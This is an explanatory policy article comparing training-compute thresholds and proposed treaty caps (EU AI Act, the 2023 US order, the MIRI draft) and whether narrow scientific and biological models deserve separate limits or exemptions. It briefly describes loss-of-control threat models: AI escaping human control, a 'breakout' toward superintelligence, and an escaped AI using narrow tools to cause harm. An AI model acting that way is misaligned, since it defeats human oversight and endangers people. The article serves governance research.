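# Separate compute thresholds and exemptions for scientific and domain-specific AI models

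## What a training compute limit is and why scientific models are a special case

A training compute limit is a legal rule that applies to an AI model based on how much calculation was used to train it. During training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in this process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The totals for large models are so high that laws write them as powers of ten. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of certain models above 10^25 FLOP, and several proposed treaties would ban training above thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

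The drafters of these rules mainly had large language models in mind, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Those are general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Laboratories also train domain-specific models, which serve one field, such as weather, proteins or materials. These models can be small or very large. They run on the same kinds of chips as language models, and their operations are counted in the same way. Anyone who writes a compute limit therefore has to decide whether to apply the common limit to them, set a separate one, or exempt them.

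### Estimating training compute

FLOP and FLOP/s are easily confused. FLOP is a total number of operations, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a machine. Some authors write FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the speed, which adds to the confusion. A fast machine that runs for an hour and a slow one that runs for a month can perform the same number of FLOP.

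The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers developers two ways to work out the total. One starts from the design of the model. For a large language model of the standard dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Each parameter accounts for about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model computes its prediction, and about four more while the training procedure works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust it. The Commission's first example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion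 training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP/s, and U their utilisation, the share of that peak they reach in practice. The Commission applies this to an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours of training, a GPU being the type of chip that does most AI work. That makes 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8, chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 percent:

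(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

The design formula, 6 × P × D, works for one family of models that excludes many scientific networks. Some of these networks apply the same parameters again at every point of a grid, or to every pair of building blocks in a molecule, so the formula can give a figure that is far too low. Their developers can instead count the operations in one pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes, or they can use chip-hours. The chip-hours method works for any model if someone kept the records. The Commission accepts either method, asks for an estimate within 30 percent, and counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision. An error of 30 percent rarely matters when the limits under discussion differ by a factor of ten. The choice of which computation to include can matter more,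 especially for models that learn from simulated data.

### Reporting thresholds and compute caps

Compute limits differ in what happens to a developer who crosses them. A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which the developer must inform a government or meet other duties, though the training remains legal. The 10^25 figure in the AI Act is a reporting threshold. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A compute cap is an amount above which training is prohibited.

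The strictest of the well-known caps comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The team's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit it explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. By the team's estimate, a run of that size costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to declare the run and get approval in advance, and the treaty body could monitor and pause it. People could keep using existing models of any size, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the further training that refines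 a model after its main run.

The limits in other proposals start higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight plans for verifying international AI agreements and found numerical limits in four: the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes how governments could build a "pause button" for large training runs; *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues); and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

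| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Approval, licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The 10^25 entry is less certain than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues say proposals often cite the figure as an initial ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny", whereas Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition. A prohibition is probably what was intended, since Koopmanschap worked on both papers and the earlier one is about stopping large runs.

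Miotti and Aguirre also want to cap the speed of computing clusters, Miotti at 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre at 10^20. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 116 days at 10^20 FLOP/s and more than three years at 10^19, so inspectors would have time to notice a violation. A speed cap applies to a machine whatever runs on it, so it is less targeted than a cap on training.

Exemptions for scientific models matter more under a training compute cap than under a reporting threshold. Exempting a protein model from a reporting threshold spares its developers some tests and paperwork. Under a cap, whether anyone may train the model at all depends on the exemption, and a badly drafted one gives developers a way to evade the ban.

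### Why regulators count operations

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which they would rather measure. A capability threshold, a trigger based on a model's performance in tests, can be applied only once the model exists. The MIRI team would prefer to limit capabilities directly but rejects the idea because a finished model that turns out to be dangerous may be impossible to contain. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers cannot reveal unknown ones.

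Training compute, by contrast, can be estimated before a run begins. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that developers may make this estimate for their own budgets. A company can therefore know early which duties it faces. An advance estimate is close to indispensable for a cap, because a ban on training has to take effect before training starts. Inspectors also need a way to apply any exemption from the cap to a model that does not exist yet.

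Outsiders can also check compute, at least in part, because training needs chips, buildings and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites and other methods can still find most undisguised facilities of about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia training chip), but that detection gets much harder below that size. Low compute limits can be reached with far fewer chips. The MIRI team calculates that 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming they run at peak speed throughout. At the 50 percent utilisation in the Commission's examples, they would need four years, but they would reach the 10^22 approval tier in about two weeks. The team argues that hobbyists will not cross that line by accident. A university research group easily could, and satellites would not detect it, so enforcing a tier that low depends on declarations and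 on tracking who owns the chips.

The remaining reason is that compute roughly tracks capability. The evidence comes from language models, where researchers found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in a model's main training run and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. With the algorithms and data quality held fixed, more compute means lower loss, and models with lower loss have tended to be better at many things. The argument therefore depends on two links, from compute to loss and from loss to useful (or dangerous) skill, and both have weakened.

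### Why the proxy is weakening

The first link depends on methods staying the same, and they have been improving fast. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year, and suspects the recent pace is faster. Even at the estimated rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

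In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's report *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes post-training, noted a user of the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), who called the news very bad for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and that the damage to a treaty depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Both points are fair, but a regulator who looked only at models above 10^26 FLOP would still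 have missed some of the most capable models of the year.

When Anthropic backed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, it called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The Chinese outlet IT之家 quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish saying this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

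Reinforcement learning has weakened the second link, from loss to skill. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. This is a bigger problem for a limit on pretraining compute than for a limit on total compute, which includes the operations used in reinforcement learning. Even a full count of training compute misses other developments. Bommasani and colleagues mention the growing use of compute when a model answers a question instead of when it trains, and the difficulty of accounting for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They conclude that governments should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best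 as an inexpensive first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

That advice suits a reporting threshold, where a closer look can follow, better than it suits a cap. If methods keep improving, the obvious way to repair a cap is to lower it, and Koopmanschap and Barten assume that thresholds will have to fall over time. The cap can then apply to scientific models that haven't changed. A weather model that was well below a cap of 10^26 may be illegal under one of 10^24, solely because of progress in language models.

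### One number for unlike models

Many supporters of a cap do not want to stop all AI. One version of their position, often called "tool AI", would permit only narrow systems that do one job, such as reading medical scans or forecasting storms, and cannot take on other tasks, whether set by a user or by the system itself. The MIRI draft does not go that far, since it leaves existing general-purpose models in use, but it does invite carve-outs for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Anyone who holds the tool view wants a rule that separates narrow systems from general ones. A compute threshold cannot do this, because the amount of computation used to train a model does not show how many things the model can do.

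The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a first indication, if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It illustrates this with two hypothetical models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. The first learned from a broad range of internet text, so it is likely a general-purpose model and the duties for such models apply. The second learned to model weather patterns and is outside the rules because it cannot produce language or turn text into images. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A system that only transcribes speech generates text and may exceed 10^23 FLOP, but it is still outside the rules because it does only one thing. A model below that threshold can still fall under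 the rules if it proves unusually versatile.

A flat cap depends only on training compute. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would prohibit both a weather model and a language model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, although extra compute affects the two quite differently. Ten times the compute may improve a weather model's forecasts, but it will not enable the model to write software. Bommasani and colleagues list this as an established defect of compute thresholds: models for different kinds of data use "vastly different amounts of training compute", so a threshold set for one kind has no particular meaning for another. The practical effect depends on the level of the cap. A cap of 10^27 would affect only enormous scientific models, while a cap of 10^24, with approval required from 10^22, would reach work that a single laboratory can do on two servers.

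A general compute limit can also be too high for some narrow models. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences may be worrying at a size where a language model could do very little. The 2023 US executive order on AI therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^26 it set for all others.

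## Choosing between a stricter limit, a looser limit and an exemption

The 2023 executive order held protein models to a stricter limit than language models, whereas the MIRI draft would let some specialised models exceed the limit at which training a language model becomes illegal. The two rules are mostly compatible because they address different dangers.

Before choosing a compute threshold, a drafter has to decide whether the rule is meant to address misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI model to do harm, for instance to design a virus, and the risk depends heavily on whether the model's subject is dangerous. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. That risk depends on whether the model can plan and act across many subjects, so a model trained only on protein sequences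 may raise concerns about misuse but not about loss of control.

### The misuse argument for a stricter limit

The case for holding biological models to a lower limit has three premises:

1. The rule exists to stop people from using AI to cause mass harm, above all with biological weapons.
2. A model trained on biological sequences can supply skills that such an attack needs.
3. Each operation of training gives such a model more of those skills than it gives a general-purpose model, which spends most of its training on other subjects.

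If all three hold, a biological model becomes dangerous at a lower level of training compute, and the limit should be lower too.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the second premise in a post on the executive order. It distinguishes chatbots, which an attacker might use to gather information and plan an attack, from biological design tools, which work on the molecules themselves. An attacker could use a design tool to create a new pathogen or toxin. The tool might also help the attacker alter a dangerous DNA sequence just enough to get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order.

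To illustrate the third premise, suppose a language model devotes one thousandth of its training compute to biological sequences. At 10^26 FLOP, it would use 10^23 FLOP on them, the same as a model trained on nothing else with 10^23 FLOP. On that assumption, a limit a thousand times lower for the specialised model lets both models use the same amount of compute on biological sequences. Nothing shows that the order's drafters reasoned this way.

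The second premise is open to doubt. CSET itself concluded that the effects of AI on biological risk were "still unclear". An attacker with a design still has to make the organism and spread it. The executive order was concerned with models that make weapons easier to obtain "for non-experts", but a protein design tool is most useful to people who already know a lot of biology. A chatbot seems more likely to help a novice. The MIRI team notes that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. A lower limit for biological-sequence models would not apply to those chatbots.

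Even if the third premise is true, a rule based on it may miss some capable models. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters. Its developers trained it with more than 10^23 operations and included large protein and gene databases in the training data. Most of the data was text, so the order's lower limit probably did not apply. Epoch adds that a model trained with 10^25 operations could take in all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences as a minority of its data. It might then match or beat specialised models whose developers had to report. The size of this gap depends on what "primarily" means in the order.

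Even if every premise holds, the argument supports a stricter limit than the one for language models but doesn't establish what that limit should be. A class of models can be more dangerous per operation than language models while every existing model in the class is harmless. The argument also applies only to fields with dangerous knowledge, so it may extend to some chemistry models but gives no reason to hold a weather model to a stricter limit.

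### The loss-of-control argument for a looser limit

The opposite case also has three premises:

1. The rule exists to prevent the creation of an AI that people cannot control.
2. To escape control, a system would have to plan, act on its own and cope with many kinds of task.
3. A model trained for one field does not acquire these abilities, however much compute goes into it.

A weather model trained with 10^25 FLOP is therefore much less alarming than a language model trained with the same amount of compute, and it can have a higher limit or none.

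Supporters of a halt mostly describe the danger in terms that fit the second premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of the MIRI draft, defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and to build powerful tools instead. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three properties. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was highly capable but narrow and easy to control, so Aguirre counts it among the least problematic kinds of AI.

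Aguirre also raises the obvious objection to the first premise, that loss of control is not the only danger. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to show that a system is not safe just because it is a tool. An exemption based only on loss of control would cover a model built to design viruses. Such a model could also add to the danger from loss of control without escaping itself, because an AI that had escaped could use it as a human attacker could.

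The third premise matters most before training, which is also when it is hardest to establish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do, but an exemption for narrow models requires such a prediction. The prediction is fairly safe for a model that takes in and outputs grids of temperature and pressure, but much less so for a language model trained on many chemistry papers. Similar systems can also be classified differently. Aguirre treats AlphaGo as narrow, but *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* list MuZero, a later game-playing program from the same company, as an example of strong generality.

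An exemption also raises a practical objection, because a very large exempt run needs a very large cluster, and its owner could switch the same chips to a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues call an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene a "breakout", and much of their draft treaty aims to make one slow and visible. The draft already allows large, monitored clusters for running existing models, so an exemption for scientific training would enlarge a risk that the treaty has to manage anyway. Inspectors would have to distinguish one kind of training from another, as well as training from use.

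### The US order: a lower threshold for biology

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

Section 4.2(b) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with more than 10^23 "using primarily biological sequence data". The Secretary of Commerce had to work with other departments to define the technical conditions for coverage and update them regularly. Both figures applied only "until such technical conditions are defined".

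Both thresholds required reporting but prohibited nothing. A company above either one had to tell the government about its training activities, who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), and how it protected the training process and the weights from attack. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until official guidance on such tests existed, the reports had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found software vulnerabilities, could influence events or could copy itself. These tests covered risks of both misuse and loss of control, but only the biological risk had its own compute threshold.

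The lower figure fitted badly with the rest of the order. Section 4.2(b) applied to "any model" above the figures, but the reporting duties were for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, and applicable across a wide range of contexts. Protein models are not trained on broad data, and their uses are mostly confined to biology. Many are also too small. ESM2-15B, a protein model from Meta that Epoch placed at the frontier, has 15 billion parameters. A company with a protein model at 2 × 10^23 operations could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report. Anyone who copies this two-level structure should define the specialised class separately from general models.

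Section 4.2(b) contains no explanation for the 10^23 figure, though the surrounding text suggests it was lower because of concern about the misuse of biology. Section 4.2(c) dealt with a different danger, that foreign customers of US cloud companies might train models for cyberattacks. It had an interim limit of 10^26 and no lower limit for biology. The 10^23 figure seems to have been chosen before the evidence was gathered. As CSET describes, the same order told the Department of Homeland Security to report on which types of AI model posed the greatest biological risks, and asked for a National Academies study of AI and biological risk.

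The drafters most likely set both limits near the top of what developers had already built. Epoch found only one biological model above 10^23, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which used about six times the limit. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the limit. The Commerce Department later wrote that the general limit exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This explanation is an inference from where the limits fell, and it doesn't establish whether 10^23 has anything to do with risk.

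The department's Bureau of Industry and Security began collecting reports through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its limits for models and clusters.

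The proposed regulation contained only the 10^26 figure and left out biological models. According to an accompanying note, the Bureau would deal with them in "a separate survey". There is no obvious public trace of that survey, which suggests that the Bureau never sent it. But the January survey went to selected companies and the Bureau treated such answers as confidential, so a second one could have gone out without much notice.

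President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, when the Bureau's rule was still a proposal. The stricter limit for biology lasted less than fifteen months and may never have produced a report. It is a useful template for drafting, but there is no record of results to show whether a stricter limit works.

### The MIRI draft: carve-outs from a prohibition

In the MIRI draft, published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues give AI takeover as the main reason for a halt and treat misuse as one of several other risks that a halt would reduce.

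Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer's government must report the run in advance and provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. They also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list, to prevent the use of new, more efficient algorithms in a permitted run.

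The notes to Article IV describe this middle tier as "reporting but not approval", but the article explicitly requires advance approval. The note is probably a slip, since the MIRI team's separate explanation of the thresholds also requires advance approval. A university group with a protein model at 3 × 10^22 FLOP would have to wait for inspectors from two governments under the article, but only file a report under the note.

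Paragraph 4 of the article lets the treaty's technical body authorise carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and anything else that its chief administrator, the Director-General, considers safe. A carve-out can permit training above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so that inspectors would need a reason to refuse. The United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, each have a veto.

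Paragraph 4 exempts nothing by itself, so it is weaker than it may look to a scientist. A weather centre that wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have to persuade the technical body to create a carve-out, and either government could block it. According to the overview in the main paper, there will be carve-outs for "safe, narrow AI activities", but the word "narrow" does not appear in paragraph 4. Carve-outs under that paragraph are defined by activity, and an activity can involve models of any breadth. Safety evaluations, for example, may well require work on general-purpose models.

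Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, but permits and encourages application-specific work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. However, Article VIII covers only research and does not lift the cap on training in Article IV. A climate scientist could lawfully research how to build a model larger than the cap allows, but would break the treaty by training it. To permit that training, a drafter would have to name those fields in the carve-out paragraph as well.

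Two details could make the limit tighter for scientific models than it first appears. The 10^23 cap on post-training covers any further training of a model that predates the treaty, so a laboratory could use ten times as much compute on a new protein model as on improving an old one. The draft also counts operations either as performed or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher, so a scientific model trained at higher numerical precision could reach the limit with fewer actual operations.

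The carve-outs have a more serious weakness for anyone who worries about misuse. The purpose of a biological design tool can fairly be described as "medical technology" or "drug discovery", but a model that proposes proteins for new medicines may also be able to propose toxins. The Director-General could decline to call such a model safe, but paragraph 4 does not require a check for misuse. An exemption written by people who fear loss of control can therefore exempt the same models that the US order singled out.

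### Miotti's and Aguirre's treatment of narrow AI

Other proposals for a cap make no exception for narrow models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate them from 10^21 FLOP, whatever their field. The ban would extend to possession and use, so a hospital running a narrow diagnostic model above 10^24 FLOP would be in breach along with the developer.

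Miotti's treaty distinguishes narrow from general AI in its ban on human-level AI, but not in its compute cap. The ban applies at any amount of compute, and its definition covers systems that perform a wide variety of tasks "without being constrained to a narrow or specific domain". Article XI lets countries add rules based on other criteria, including the domains in which a system can be applied. A country could therefore adopt a stricter limit for biology, but it could not exempt a weather model from the cap without breaking the treaty. The preamble names both uncontrolled AI and human misuse as dangers, and setting the same low cap for every model is at least a consistent response for someone who fears both and does not trust any definition of narrow AI.

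*A Narrow Path*, the later plan from Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* by the blogger starship006 (2024), one of the plan's safety conditions is to limit the general intelligence of AI systems. That condition leaves room for leniency towards narrow models but does not itself exempt them.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP applies to every model, but narrow models below the cap get lighter treatment. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that sets out the plan, proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of narrow systems could remain under ordinary, fault-based liability. To qualify, a system must be specifically designed and trained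 for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. The developer must make the case in writing, and an agency or accredited auditor must accept it.

Aguirre's safety rules use the same three properties. A developer whose system is strong in only one of them has no duties before training. If the system is strong in two, the developer must register it, and if it is strong in all three, the government must approve a safety and security plan in advance. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of strong intelligence and a counterexample to generality. AlphaFold also takes no actions of its own, so its developer could presumably train a successor without registering it, as long as the run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, where a general reporting duty begins.

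That result would surprise anyone worried about biological weapons. Aguirre's plan is organised around loss of control, but it treats biology as a special case. In a footnote, Aguirre writes that an expert virology system, "even if narrow and passive", should probably go into a higher tier, and that the former US order had some of this structure.

### Writing a rule against both dangers

A drafter who fears both dangers can test separately for a model's breadth and its hazardous subject matter, rather than pick one compromise number. General-purpose models stay under the common cap. Narrow models in harmless fields, such as weather, get a higher limit or an exemption. Narrow models in hazardous fields can also leave the common cap, since a protein model is no more likely to escape control than a weather model, but they should have a separate, much lower threshold.

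The duties at that lower threshold can usually be milder than a ban. The MIRI team wants a ban in advance because a finished AI may be impossible to contain. That reason hardly applies to a protein model, which does nothing until somebody runs it. If tests show that the model can design dangerous viruses, the developer can still withhold and secure it, so reporting and testing after training may be soon enough.

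Tests after training are soon enough only if the developer has not already published the model. Epoch found that the vast majority of the biological-sequence models it surveyed had freely downloadable weights. The US order had companies report how they protected their weights, but this information is of no use when anyone can copy them. A threshold aimed at misuse should therefore require developers to delay publication until testers have finished. Where theft by a capable government is a serious worry, approval before training is safer.

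General-purpose models that have learned a lot of biology should have to satisfy both sets of rules. METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for company safety policies from an organisation that evaluates AI models, works roughly this way. A company that adopts it checks that its models are below a threshold of general capability and have had no more special training on biological data than a typical large language model. A model that fails either check comes under stricter measures. A compute cap could also use two separate checks, but it could not copy the template directly, because a cap has to apply before training starts and the template relies on tests during development and before release.

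How much a law needs separate thresholds and exemptions depends on how high its compute cap is. At a cap of 10^27 FLOP, an exemption for science is hardly urgent, because xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest biological model in Epoch's survey, used less than a thousandth of that. A separate biological threshold is more important at that cap, because Aguirre's general reporting duty begins only at 10^25. The MIRI draft's approval tier begins at 10^22, a tenth of the old US order's threshold for biological models, so every model that the order would have covered already needs approval. The draft would not need a lower threshold for biology, only a sentence that excludes hazardous biological models from the carve-outs and the presumption of approval. Exemptions for other fields, however, become urgent at a cap of 10^24.

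In doubtful cases the common cap should apply until the developer has shown that the model is narrow, much as Aguirre requires for lighter liability. Wrongly granting an exemption may permit the training that the cap exists to prevent, which is worse than delaying a useful scientific model. A drafter who doubts that inspectors can apply any definition of narrowness may still prefer a flat cap with no exemptions, though a lower cap would then block more scientific work.

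| Danger the rule addresses | Kind of model | Recommended direction |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Narrow, hazardous field (such as virology) | Stricter: a lower threshold for reporting and testing, with publication on hold until the tests are complete |
| Misuse | Narrow, harmless field (such as weather) | Looser limit or exemption |
| Loss of control | Narrow, any field | Looser limit or exemption |
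| Loss of control | General-purpose | Common cap, no exemption |
| Both | Narrow, harmless field | Looser limit or exemption, once the developer has shown that the model is narrow |
| Both | Narrow, hazardous field | Exemption from the common cap, but a separate and lower threshold for reporting or approval |
| Both | General-purpose, with substantial biological training | Common cap and the biological threshold together |

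## Setting the number for biological models

A drafter setting a separate, lower threshold for biological models would ideally put the dangerous ones above it and the harmless ones below, but the training totals of the best-known models make this look impossible. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins not found in nature, used about a five-hundredth of the 10^23 operations at which the 2023 order's reporting duty began. Evo 2, a DNA model, used more than twenty times the order's threshold, yet the released version is close to useless for work on human viruses.

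### Training compute of the main models

The figures for RFdiffusion and AlphaFold 3 come from *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit. Most of the other models in the table are biological language models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text.

| Model | Main use | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^24? | Above 10^26? |
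|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | Designing proteins | 2.14 × 10^20 | No | No | No |
| ESM3, open version (1.4 billion parameters) | Predicting and designing proteins | about 2.5 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
| Evo 1 | Modelling and designing DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Carbon-X (2026), DNA training stage only | Answering questions about DNA | about 2.5 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Evo 2, smaller version (7 billion) | Modelling and designing DNA | about 10^23 | Borderline | No | No |
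| AlphaFold 3 | Predicting molecular structure | 1.38 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Predicting and designing proteins | about 6 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| ESM3, largest version (98 billion) | Predicting and designing proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes, by 7 percent | No |
| Evo 2, larger version (40 billion) | Modelling and designing DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | No |

The Evo 2 figure is easy to check. According to Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The formula for language models gives:

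6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers' estimate is slightly higher because they use the more exact count of 40.3 billion parameters. The estimate for the smaller version, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, is almost exactly 10^23, so an error well within the European Commission's 30 percent tolerance would determine whether its developers had to report.

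Carbon-X, one of the newest models, was released in November 2026 by a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with several research institutes. *Hugging Face 开源 Carbon‑X* (杨, 2026) reports that the team started with Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on 300 billion tokens of DNA, biology papers and general text. The formula gives 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP for that stage. The total would also include the training of Qwen3-14B, so a rule has to specify whether developers who adapt someone else's model must count the original training.

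The public descriptions of two other large 2026 releases emphasise data rather than compute. Basecamp Research, a biotechnology company, released its EDEN models in January. They were trained on a private genomic database of 9.7 trillion DNA tokens, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *EDEN Models Leverage a Million Species and 10‑Billion‑Scale Gene Data*. By the formula, a single pass through that much data would use more than 10^23 FLOP for any model with more than about 1.7 billion parameters, and more than 10^24 for any model with more than about 17 billion. Biohub, a US research organisation, released the protein model ESMC in May. It was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, roughly as many natural proteins as the largest ESM3 model. To calculate training compute from either figure, a regulator would need the parameter count and the number of passes through the data.

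### The wrong figure for the open version of ESM3

ESM3 comes in three sizes. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while users reach the two larger ones through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version and conclude that even this one exceeds 10^23 by an order of magnitude. The formula rules that out. A model with 1.4 billion parameters that read the 771 billion tokens in the dataset once would need

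6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

which is less than a hundredth of the figure they give.

The figure is for the largest version of ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the model, puts it at 1.07 × 10^24. The formula gives nearly the same total, 1.06 × 10^24, when applied to the roughly 1.8 trillion tokens the model processed. Using the 771 billion unique tokens instead gives only 4.5 × 10^23, because the model saw many of them more than once. The smaller, open version processed about 300 billion tokens, for a total of 2.5 × 10^21, or a fortieth of the old US threshold.

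The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues chose to study the open version as the easiest for an attacker to copy and run. A threshold of 10^23 would cover the version behind a safety filter but miss the one anybody can download. This gap is less worrying because the developers took precautions with the open version. As Rivera describes, they removed virus proteins and other potentially worrying sequences from its training data, and disabled its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. The open version was then much worse than a small version trained on the full data at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The difference came from the choice of training data, which a count of operations does not measure.

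### How much extra compute helps

The case for any compute threshold assumes that larger models can do more. The ESM3 developers tested this on a difficult design problem. Each model had 128 attempts per task to design a protein that would hold a few specified building blocks in exact positions around a small molecule. A separate program, ESMFold, predicted how each design would fold, and the developers counted a task as solved if at least one design matched the specification. They then tuned each model by showing it good and bad designs for the same prompt, and repeated the test. They also ran RFdiffusion on the same tasks for comparison.

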